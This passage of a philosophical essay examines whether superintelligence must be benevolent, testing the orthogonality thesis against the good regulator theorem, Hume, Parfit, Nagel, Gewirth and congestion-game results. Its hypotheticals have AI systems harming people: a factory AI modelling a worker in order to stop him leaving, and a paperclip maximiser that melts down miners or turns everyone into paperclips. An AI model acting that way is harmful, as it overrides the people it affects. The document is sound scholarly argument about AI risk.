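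Another commenter, G. Gordon Worley III, objects that humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others, whereas a superintelligence might use separate machinery. White discusses a similar worry, that newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which suggests that some of our empathy is innate. The reply is that evolution's wiring is just a shortcut, and that a machine with enough data could learn the same functions. But a machine could learn to predict when babies will cry without being moved by their crying. When an AI simulates a worker who wants to go home, the wish belongs to the simulated worker, and the AI can use it to work out how to stop the real worker from leaving.

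### Care as part of intelligence

One creature's trouble sometimes becomes another's. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, describe gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells in a body. When an injury causes a burst of calcium in one cell, the calcium can pass straight into the next, and nothing about it shows where it came from. The second cell reacts as if it had been injured itself. A cell that harmed its neighbour would suffer the effects within seconds, so it benefits from cooperating. Doctor and colleagues point out that the cells are as selfish as before, but each serves a larger self.

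Doctor and colleagues build a theory of intelligence on examples like this. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be for an agent, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and seek relief. In their theory, an agent's sophistication depends on the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium can manage the sugar around it, a dog probably cannot care about what will happen 100 miles away in two months, and a human can work for things that will happen after their own death. An agent that adds other creatures' stress to its own goals has more to keep track of and more problems to solve, so they conclude that caring about others makes it more intelligent. They take the Buddhist Bodhisattva, who vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, as a model for designing AI.

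This may be good advice for designers, but it reverses the direction of the interdependence argument. The claim is that care leads to intelligence, which leaves open whether a system that became intelligent another way would care. The size of an agent's goals is also a poor guide to its kindness. An AI that wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips has much larger goals than a nurse trying to get six patients through the night. Doctor and colleagues draw separate boundaries around what an agent can physically bring about and what it cares about, and they note that some things fall inside the first but outside the second. The paperclip maker's workers are an example.

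Doctor and colleagues also report the traditional Buddhist claim that someone who sees through the illusion of a separate self will stop favoring that self and will care for everyone equally. This insight might well change a selfish person. But the paperclip maker's goal is to make paperclips, not to benefit itself, so it could give up all belief in a self and go on making them.

### The good regulator theorem

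White argues that indifference is incoherent, but then concedes that a gap remains between modelling suffering and caring about it. A chess grandmaster can model an opponent's strategy perfectly without trying to help the opponent win. White then suggests several pressures that might lead a superintelligence to care about the suffering it models, and supports one of them with a theorem.

The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to events to control an outcome, such as a thermostat or an air traffic controller. White reads the theorem as showing that a system will come to mirror its environment as it gets better at controlling it. On this reading, a system in a world full of agents who suffer would absorb the facts about suffering into how it makes decisions. Keeping its values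 separate from those facts would then waste effort, and a system under pressure to be efficient would stop doing it.

What Conant and Ashby prove is much more limited. They measure a regulator's success by how little the outcomes vary, using a quantity called entropy. If outcome $z_k$ occurs with probability $p(z_k)$, the entropy of the outcomes is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log_2 p(z_k)$$

The entropy of the outcome, $H(Z)$, is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that makes $H(Z)$ as low as possible always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They call the regulator a model of the system in the sense that its actions are a function of the system's states.

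To prove this, suppose that in a given state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes takes an action that leads to another. It could make the outcomes less varied by shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one, so it was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose among several actions in the same state, but only if they all lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator would always take the same one.

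This has little to do with the regulator's aims, as a small example shows. Suppose hot and cold days are equally common, and someone lives in a room with a machine that can heat or cool it. The person is comfortable if the machine heats the room on cold days and cools it on hot days, and suffers otherwise.

| Regulator | Cold days | Hot days | Result for the occupant | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
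| Kind | Heats | Cools | Always comfortable | 0 |
| Cruel | Cools | Heats | Always suffers | 0 |
| Inflexible | Heats | Heats | Comfortable half the time | 1 bit |

The kind regulator and the cruel one are equally successful by the theorem's measure, and both respond to the weather by a fixed rule, so both count as models. These responses make each regulator effective, but the theorem gives neither a reason to prefer comfort to suffering.

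Conant and Ashby begin their paper with a set of "good" outcomes, but they specify it as part of the problem. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, and the good outcomes are the ones in which the shot hits the bird. Anticipating the pheasant better makes the hunter more likely to harm it.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a better regulator will contain a more detailed copy of its surroundings. The function can assign the same action to many states, so the regulator only has to tell states apart when they call for different responses. To choose between kind and harsh treatment, the paperclip maker only needs to know whether distress would reduce the nominal 120 boxes by more than a sixth. Its goal can be even simpler, since it only requires counting paperclips. Adding the workers' welfare would complicate the goal, so pressure towards efficiency gives the AI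 no obvious reason to add it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original theorem doesn't quite establish the claim in its title, because a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model. In their version, an agent counts as a good regulator if there is at least one set of good states that the agent and its environment will never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses, although the beliefs may be trivial.

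The proof works for any set of good states that meets this condition. For a thermostat, they might be the states in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. An observer supplies the good set, such as the machine's designer, who knows what it is for. Virgo and colleagues say they don't expect this set to be a physical property of the system, so even the improved theorem takes the goal as given.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises people who use the theorem in a similar way to argue that machines which regulate their surroundings well must be conscious. A thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, but nobody concludes that it has experiences or cares about the people in the room.

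### From constraint to attractor

White gives other reasons why a superintelligence would come to care. It might revise its basic concepts so thoroughly that a goal like making paperclips no longer made sense to it, and it might find that cooperation is in its interest when other powerful agents might exist. White also argues that suffering people fight back and behave unpredictably, whereas people who are doing well are easier to work with, so a system that aims to keep its surroundings predictable would avoid causing suffering.

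But such a system could make people more predictable by sedating them or locking them up, or it could do without them, as the paperclip maker does. White adds that flourishing people are more creative and surprising, and that an open-ended intelligence would want to learn from them. That gives the system a reason to let people flourish if it values surprises, but a system that values predictability has some reason to stop them from flourishing.

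The essay's title says that superintelligence is "necessarily empathetic", but White eventually concedes that the argument supports only an "attractor", meaning that systems tend towards empathy as they become more intelligent, although some might escape. White also claims that every pressure we can identify pushes towards empathy, so the burden of proof falls on those who disagree. But in the factory example, the AI that cared about its workers made 100 boxes a day and the one that didn't made 110. An owner who chose between them by output would choose the one that didn't care, which is a pressure away from empathy.

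The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already objected to the orthogonality thesis on grounds of likelihood. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he grants that the thesis may be true in principle but proposes an "Interdependency Thesis", which says that intelligence and final goals are highly correlated in practice. In *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay on Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel compares strange combinations of intelligence and goal to events that classical thermodynamics allows but that are extremely unlikely. The AIs we get will develop from systems that people build and teach, so their goals will not be a random sample of all possible goals.

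This position is more defensible than White's, but it leaves open which goals correlate with high intelligence, which might be compassion, curiosity or conquest. Goertzel tends to agree with Bostrom that an AI free to modify itself will probably end up with goals different from its original ones, and he partly agrees that its new goals will have little in common with human values. He is much less convinced that this would lead to human extinction.

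Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Goertzel why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it. Goertzel had suggested that a superintelligence is unlikely to have the goal of calculating the digits of pi, because the task doesn't require superintelligence. A commenter replied that plenty of clever people happily spend their lives on pi. Goertzel acknowledged that he could not fully justify his confidence that an AI would turn out benevolent "if raised properly", and that for him, as for his opponents, "reason is far weaker than intuition".

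Goertzel's reference to upbringing suggests a more modest role for modelling other minds. He thinks an AI might absorb complex human values by dealing with people, and it would have to understand them fairly well to do that. He adds that it could still learn the wrong lessons. For example, a con artist and a doctor may both have learned a lot about people by spending time with them.

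## Can a final goal be irrational?

Many people would call it crazy to care only about paperclips, even for an agent that understood everyone around it and never chose a bad plan. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what can count as a mistake in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do. Some philosophers think only plans and beliefs can be mistaken, while others think certain final goals are mistakes in themselves.

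### Hume on means and ends

The best-known argument against judging final goals irrational comes from David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume thinks we use reason to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. He argues that neither kind of knowledge moves anyone to act without a desire. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay his debts, and we don't care whether one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both.

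Hume allows that a desire can be unreasonable when it rests on a false belief about what exists, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, he says, the fault lies in the belief. Someone who wants a fruit because she expects it to taste good will stop wanting it when she learns that it doesn't. If she has made no such mistake, her desire is not unreasonable. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

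If Hume is right, discovering that everything is connected can correct an agent's choice of means, but it can't show that the agent's final goal is mistaken. He suggests it might seem to because some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people confuse them with conclusions of reason. Someone who studies how people depend on one another, and comes away wanting to look after them all, may think she inferred this goal from the facts when it came from a calm desire.

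### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a counterexample to Hume's view that a preference is irrational only if it rests on a false belief. The man would choose a more painful operation on a Tuesday over a less painful one on another day. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a label on a calendar. He has no false beliefs, yet, as Parfit says, it seems irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

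A follower of Hume can accept part of this. Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that we could call certain combinations of desires irrational, such as caring about pain on every day but one, without calling any single desire irrational. But then the man could become rational by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, which does not seem like an improvement. Parfit therefore holds that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they want now. In a later paper, Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories, on which our desires or aims provide all our reasons for acting, with value-based theories, on which facts about what is worth wanting provide them.

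The philosopher David Sobel replies on behalf of desire-based theories that the man will want the agony to stop when Tuesday comes, so he will have a reason to avoid it then. Perhaps a reason that someone will have later is also a reason to prepare now. Chappell answers that this explains at most why the man should act to avoid the agony, not why he should want to avoid it. Sobel's reply also gives a future desire to count blades of grass, or to be in agony, the same weight as a future desire to escape agony.

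The man's indifference to future Tuesdays may also be bad planning. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman called Hortense who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital and outwit a future self who knows the whole plan. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that Hortense seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. But Street also describes a creature that feels pain on Tuesdays and is calm about it, and Petersen agrees that this creature could coherently be indifferent to Tuesdays.

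A paperclip maximiser is more like Street's calm creature than like Hortense, because it wants paperclips every day and its present goals don't conflict with its future ones. We need the stronger, value-based view to criticise it. Even Parfit's principle may not apply to it, since a machine that feels nothing has no agony of its own to avoid. Its critics need to show that it has a reason to care about other people's agony.

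### One agent among many

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), argued that from "the point of view of the Universe" one person's good matters no more than anybody else's. If an egoist says that his own happiness is good, and not just good for him, he must admit that the same amount of happiness in someone else would be equally good. But he can instead claim only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, and let other people pursue theirs. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Sidgwick calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and admits he can't see how to prove that it shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at.

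In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tries to prove that altruism is rationally required. He starts with prudence. Someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning now, even if he doesn't feel like it, because the present is only one time among others that are equally real. Nagel thinks altruism has the same structure, because each of us is only one person among others who are equally real. If I judge that I have a reason to stop my own pain, I should be able to make the same judgement about myself without considering which person I am, and it should still incline me to act. Nagel argues that this is possible only if my pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. He regards denying this as a kind of solipsism, because someone who denies it can't fully think of himself as one person among others.

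An egoist can reply that all people are equally real and that each has a reason to relieve their own pain. This principle applies to everyone alike, but it gives nobody a reason to relieve a stranger's pain. Nagel's argument works only if anyone who judges that another person has a reason to do something must be inclined to help them, and the egoist does not obviously have to accept that. Nagel later conceded, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that a person can have reasons that nobody else shares.

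Parfit used the comparison between times and people differently. Suppose Dana can have 10 units of pleasure today, give herself 30 next year, or give a stranger 60. The egoist tells her to take the 30, because it matters who gets the pleasure but not when. Parfit thought this position was unstable. If Dana can ask why she should make sacrifices for a stranger, she can also ask why she should make them now for the person she will be next year. The egoist might answer that pain feels just as bad whenever it happens, but it also feels just as bad whoever it happens to. So the egoist should either become fully impartial and tell Dana to choose the 60, or say that only her present aims count and let her take the 10 if she now wants it.

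This is a good argument against egoism, but the paperclip maximiser isn't an egoist. It doesn't care who makes the paperclips or when, so we could call it impartial. Its critics object that it values the wrong thing, and seeing itself as one agent among many won't change what it values.

### From needs to rights

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to derive morality from the bare fact of acting for a purpose. If the argument works, it applies to a paperclip maximiser as much as to a person:

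1. An agent that acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good, at least good enough to pursue.
2. It can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, which implies that others ought not to take them away.
4. Its ground for claiming this right is simply that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so it must accept that they all have the same right.
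6. It ought therefore to respect their freedom and well-being as well as its own.

Most critics reject the third step, because needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player may need her queen to win, but she doesn't have to think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Gewirth replies that an agent who claimed no right would be accepting that others are permitted to take away what it needs. The critic can answer that the agent will resist them as hard as it can, without thinking they are doing anything wrong. Gewirth also says that the claim is only prudential at this stage, so the agent makes it from its own point of view. But then the fifth step shows only that every agent has prudential grounds for demanding freedom, which two agents can both accept while they continue to fight.

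Gewirth's second step resembles the claim that agents depend on a network. In both his argument and the interdependence argument, it is hard to get from what an agent needs to what it ought to respect. Even if Gewirth is right about rights, his conclusion would forbid the maximiser from melting down the miners but wouldn't require it to aim at the highest total welfare.

### Collective self-defeat

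In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes fishermen who share a lake. Each catches more by not holding back, whatever the others do, but if none of them holds back they all end up with far fewer fish. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose there are 101 fishermen, who catch 100 fish each if they all hold back. Overfishing adds 10 to a fisherman's own catch and takes half a fish from each of the other 100. If $k$ of the others overfish, his catch is

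$$C = 100 + 10d - \frac{k}{2}$$

where $d$ is 1 if he overfishes and 0 if he doesn't. If they all overfish, each catches 60. A fisherman who then holds back alone catches only 50.

Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, they will all achieve the aims it gives them less well than if no one had followed it. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself fails in this way in the lake example. Fullhart (2023) points out in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that direct self-defeat can happen to ideal reasoners who have all the relevant information.

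Parfit holds that overfishing is rational in self-interested terms even when each fisherman knows that he belongs to a group that is ruining itself, so the self-interest theory does not refute itself. A theory of individual rationality is about what each person should do, and each fisherman who follows this one catches 10 more fish than he otherwise would. The harm to him comes from the others' choices. David Gauthier argued that acting rationally requires acting morally, even when that is worse for us, but Parfit (2001) rejects the argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

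Parfit holds morality to a different standard, because he thinks a moral theory should work when everyone follows it. Ordinary morality fails this test too. Two parents might each have to choose between giving their own child a benefit and enabling the other parent to give theirs a larger one. If both put their own child first, both children get less. Parfit thinks we should revise ordinary morality to deal with such cases. Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject any theory of what we ought to do, including a moral one. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that even morality can't always avoid self-defeat.

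According to the interdependence argument, an agent with a narrow goal undermines its own pursuit of that goal. On the lake, the fishermen's narrow goals lead them to undermine one another's pursuits, but no fisherman undermines his own. A single company that owned all 101 boats would hold back out of pure greed, because each boat that overfished would gain it 10 extra fish and lose it 50. As Parfit says, the fishermen could also escape the problem if they cared enough about each other, but then they would have different final goals.

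Unselfish agents with different aims can also be collectively self-defeating. Chappell discusses a case of Yudkowsky's in which a human who wants to save lives faces an alien that wants paperclips. Whatever the alien does, the human saves a billion more lives by defecting than by cooperating, though the alien gets two fewer paperclips. Defecting therefore seems the benevolent choice, provided that it doesn't affect what the alien does. But if both defect, they save one billion lives and gain one paperclip, whereas if both cooperate, they save two billion lives and gain two paperclips.

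### From "irrational" to "won't happen"

Suppose Parfit's value-based view is right and it is irrational to live for paperclips. A superintelligence might live for them anyway, since people often do things they have most reason not to do. To predict that it wouldn't, we need grounds to think that more intelligent agents respond better to their reasons.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a superintelligent mind should be able to think about its goals and revise them on ethical grounds, because humans can do this and superintelligence usually means outdoing humans in virtually every domain. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving given goals, but say that the usual argument for existential risk from AI switches between this narrow sense of intelligence and the broader one.

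Müller and Cannon ask why an AI built to win at Go would work out that killing everyone improves its chances, but never that killing everyone "has negative utility". Häggström replies that the AI could consider that claim. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false, so an intelligent system would avoid believing it. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the AI can agree that the claim is true and still go ahead, because its only goal is to win at Go.

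The reply is weaker if some things are objectively wrong. Häggström lists what the optimist would need:

- There are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He doubts that all three are true, but admits that if they are, much of his defence of the orthogonality thesis fails. This includes his answer to Lindenfors that a machine which rose above paperclips never really had them as its goal. That answer assumed that a machine can have making paperclips as a stable final goal, which the realist disputes.

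*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It says there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values, whatever the AI's designers want, if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. But the paper observes that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. An AI might therefore know a moral law as well as it knows arithmetic and still break it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third condition. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who calls the idea that some beliefs motivate by themselves the "motivating belief objection." Bostrom tried to answer this objection, and Danaher finds one of his replies hard to defeat: a highly intelligent agent might never form such beliefs. Developers will presumably want their AI to believe true things, but they may not need it to believe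 moral truths. Danaher has some sympathy for the objection, but thinks we should proceed for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least minimally motivated not to do it. Externalists deny that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily linked. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 per cent favoured internalism, while 45 per cent favoured externalism. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

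Dung's main reply grants the strongest version of internalism, on which a genuine moral judgement always comes with some motivation. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't deny that someone could talk and behave like this, but they say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

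A realist could object that the machine would then lack moral knowledge, and so would fall short of superintelligence. But on this account its judgements aren't genuine because it lacks the motivation, and it could lack that without making worse predictions or plans. To rule the machine out, the realist would have to show that understanding morality produces the motivation. That is a claim about how minds work, and defining "moral judgement" can't settle it.

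The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that removing one would badly damage the other. Dung answers that even if a capable system has to be good at moral reasoning, it may still not care about the conclusions. This answer doesn't refute Railton's hypothesis if the system develops a disposition to act on moral considerations and not just an ability to recognise them. A little historical evidence supports a link in humans. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has noted that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, though Dung mentions Werner Heisenberg as a striking exception. But all these scientists began with human motives and a human upbringing, so we can't infer much from them about a machine that had neither. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence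 does not imply benevolence*, consider several ways in which intelligence might lead to kindness and find them insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately provide for them.

Even if a superintelligence discovered and obeyed the moral truth, the result might be bad for us. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a world where the right thing to do is maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. It would reach the global optimum, measured by total pleasure, and destroy the human network in the process.

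### Learning a final goal

Petersen's argument starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal. An AI built to maximise paperclips would need to know whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that no one could ever use because all the paper and people had been turned into more paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its final goal is, and Petersen thinks that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it. This argument doesn't require the AI to discover any moral facts.

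Petersen sees that Hume's view threatens the idea that an AI could learn its final goal. An AI can only learn something if there is a standard for getting it right. If that standard is a further goal, then the further goal was the real final goal all along, and if there is no standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence among the AI's beliefs, plans and possible versions of its goal, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He accepts that coherence is probably not enough to make an agent good, since, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard has pointed out, a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent.

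Petersen adds that a program can copy itself, and that there may be no answer to which copy will be the original. A paperclip maximiser planning for next year cares that some successor will carry on its work, whether or not that successor is itself. Petersen argues that it should think about its past in the same way. Its human designers gave it its goal, so it is their successor, and what they wanted helps to determine what it should want. It would realise that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' goals are also connected with other people's, with no sharp line between them. By trying to make all these goals cohere, the AI would be doing something very like ethics.

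It is plausible that a paperclip maximiser has reason to consider its successors, because they will make the paperclips it wants. It is harder to accept that it has reason to consider its designers. A woman may know why her parents brought her up to be a doctor and still not think she ought to be one. The AI has a reason to consult its designers if it is trying to find out what they meant, but then it already aims to do what they meant. Without that aim, it might find a simpler way to make its goal coherent, such as deciding that anything made of bent wire counts as a paperclip.

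Even without a sharp line between agents, the AI could give full weight to its own copies, less to its designers and almost none to strangers. If it did count everyone equally, it would still have to choose between the highest total welfare and the best result for the worst-off, and it could pursue either coherently.

Petersen calls this the best story he can come up with, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He says the argument may not apply to goals simple enough to specify in advance. He thinks "we would still be in serious trouble" if engineers could define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and if wanting as many as possible were enough to get a superintelligence started.

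## Do agents who understand a network reach its best outcome?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who fully understand their situation still end up with an outcome that both dislike. The same can happen to thousands of agents, and mathematical models of traffic show how much they lose. Every driver in these models wants a short journey. The global optimum is the assignment of drivers to roads that gives the lowest total travel time. It also gives the highest total welfare if we measure a driver's welfare by time saved.

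### Pigou's two roads

The simplest case comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel from one town to another by either a wide road or a short one. The wide road always takes an hour, while the short road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it.

The short road never takes more than an hour, so every driver chooses it. It then takes exactly an hour, nobody can gain by switching, and the total cost is 1. If only a share $x$ took the short road, the total would be

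$$C(x) = x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1$$

The total cost is lowest when $x$ is ½, where it equals ¾. Half the drivers then arrive in 30 minutes, and the other half still take an hour. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost, so here it is 1 ÷ ¾, or 4/3.

Each driver knows both travel times, knows that the others know them too, and can work out the best split in a few seconds. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, distinguish the loss caused by a lack of coordination from the losses caused by a lack of information or computing power, and here only coordination is lacking. At the best split, a driver on the wide road can save half an hour by moving to the short one. The move delays everyone already there, but the driver's own share of that delay is tiny. As on Parfit's lake, the harm that each agent suffers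 comes from what the others do.

### How large the loss can be

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any network, however large, in which each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic. Their proof splits the traffic into two halves:

1. Take the equilibrium and remove half the traffic from every road. With linear costs, the pattern that remains is the cheapest way to route that half. It costs at least a quarter as much as the equilibrium, because there are half as many drivers and each journey takes at least half as long.
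2. Now add the other half. Each new driver adds their own travel time plus the delay they cause, and on any route this comes to at least what a driver pays at the equilibrium. So the second half costs at least half as much as the whole equilibrium.
3. Any way of routing all the traffic therefore costs at least ¼ + ½ = ¾ of the equilibrium cost.

In the best outcome of Pigou's example, half the drivers take the short road and add ¼ to the total travel time, while the other half take the wide road and add ½, so the example meets the bound exactly.

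If travel times can rise more steeply with traffic, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the short road takes $x^{10}$ hours, so it is quick until nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it and spend an hour there. The best plan sends about 21 per cent of them along the wide road, and the rest arrive in under six minutes. The ratio is about 3.5, and with $x^{100}$ it is about 18. Even so, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than the best plan would need for twice as much traffic.

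### When better information makes everyone worse off

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that a new road can lengthen everybody's journey. Suppose drivers can go from start to finish through either of two villages, V and W:

| Road | Travel time in hours |
|---|---|
| Start to V | $x$ |
| V to finish | 1 |
| Start to W | 1 |
| W to finish | $x$ |

The drivers divide evenly between the two routes, and each journey takes 1.5 hours. Then somebody builds a link from V to W that takes no time to cross. The road from the start to V is never slower than the road from the start to W, and the road from W to the finish is never slower than the road from V to the finish. So every driver goes from the start to V, across to W and on to the finish, which takes two hours. Everyone would be better off if the link closed, but a driver who avoids it while the others use it still takes two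 hours.

A more accurate model of a network can make everyone who has it worse off. If the link had always been there but nobody knew about it, telling all the drivers would have the same effect as building it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, show more generally that when a group of drivers learns about extra routes, those same drivers can end up with longer journeys. They also show that the only networks where this can never happen are chains of sections in which every route through a section has at least one road that no other route through it uses. Few real road networks look like this.

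According to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), researchers have observed Braess's paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) found in simulations that the paradox can still occur when drivers use the kind of information navigation apps provide.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested 18 copies of the language model GPT-4o on a similar network for 40 rounds. At equilibrium, each agent's cost is 300 without the link and 360 with it. In an earlier experiment with 18 people, an average of 14.8 took the route that used the link. The language models' choices depended on how the researchers described the previous rounds. When each agent received a full transcript of its own payoffs and how many agents had taken each route,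 an average of 4.7 of the 18 used the link. When each agent received a short summary of only its own choices and how much better it could have done, the average was 17.7. Agents that saw their own mistakes more clearly came closer to the equilibrium and its higher cost.

### Drivers who care about everyone

Perhaps the drivers do badly only because they are selfish. According to the interdependence argument, agents who understood the network would pursue the good of the whole, so we should check what happens if the drivers pursue that goal.

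On Pigou's roads, this solves the problem. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, models an altruistic driver as one who counts the delay she causes to others as well as her own travel time. If a road takes $\ell(x)$ hours, she treats its cost as

$$\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$$

The second term is the extra delay to the drivers already there. She therefore weighs $2x$ for the short road against 1 for the wide road, so altruists stop joining the short road once half of them are on it. If all drivers are such altruists and each is a negligible part of the traffic, they reach the optimum on any network. As with Ann and Bob, changing the drivers' final goals produces the best outcome, which understanding alone could not do.

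A mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can do worse than an entirely selfish population. Suppose half the drivers are altruists, and everyone can use a motorway that takes $2x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of all drivers on it. The altruists' only alternative is a back road that takes 1.9 hours, while the selfish drivers can take a ring road that always takes one hour. If the altruists behaved selfishly, they would all use the motorway, the others would take the ring road, and everyone would travel for an hour. But an altruist on the motorway counts her own hour plus an hour of delay to others, so she prefers the 1.9-hour back road. As the altruists leave, selfish drivers move over from the ring road until the motorway takes an hour again. The selfish drivers still travel for an hour, the altruists now travel for 1.9 hours, and the average rises from 1 hour to 1.45.

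Brown proved that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, the total travel time of a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can be up to 1.5 times that of an entirely selfish population. The worst case occurs when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. An altruist who foresaw that a selfish driver would take her place on the motorway would stay on it. Better prediction would help here because she already cares about the total travel time.

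*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that extra altruists never increase total travel time on networks of this type if all drivers have access to the same routes and no part of the network behaves like Braess's. The motorway example breaks the first condition because the altruists can't use the ring road and the selfish drivers can't use the back road.

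### Why a shared goal is not enough

When there are only a few agents, one agent's choice can noticeably affect the others, and even a population of perfect altruists can get stuck. In the model that Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, use, agent $i$ tries to minimise

$$(1 - \alpha)\,C_i + \alpha\,C$$

where $C_i$ is the agent's own cost and $C$ is the total. An agent with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\alpha = 1$ cares only about the total. Chen and colleagues study linear congestion games, in which each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and each resource gets slower in proportion to the number of users it adds.

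For these games the price of anarchy is $(5 + 4\alpha)/(2 + \alpha)$, which rises with the agents' altruism, $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues credit this result to Caragiannis and others. But the best equilibrium improves as altruism increases, and its cost is at most $2/(1 + \alpha)$ times the optimum.

| Altruism ($\alpha$) | Worst equilibrium, any linear game | Upper bound on best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium, one resource each from a shared list |
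|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

One of their examples has three agents, three large machines and three small ones. For each agent using a machine, the cost is twice the machine's number of users if it is large, and equal to that number if it is small. Each agent has a simple plan that uses one large machine and one small one, and an elaborate plan that uses two large machines and one small one. If all three follow their simple plans, no machine is shared, so each agent's cost is 2 + 1 = 3 and the total is 9. If all three follow their elaborate plans, every large machine has two users and every small one has one, so each agent's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27.

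Suppose all three agents are following their elaborate plans and only one switches to its simple plan. That plan uses the large machine that both of the others are using and a small machine that one of them is using. The agent's cost falls from 9 to 8, but the others' combined cost rises by 1, so the total is still 27. A selfish agent would switch, but an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to, even though it knows that the total would fall to 21 if two of them switched and to 9 if all three did.

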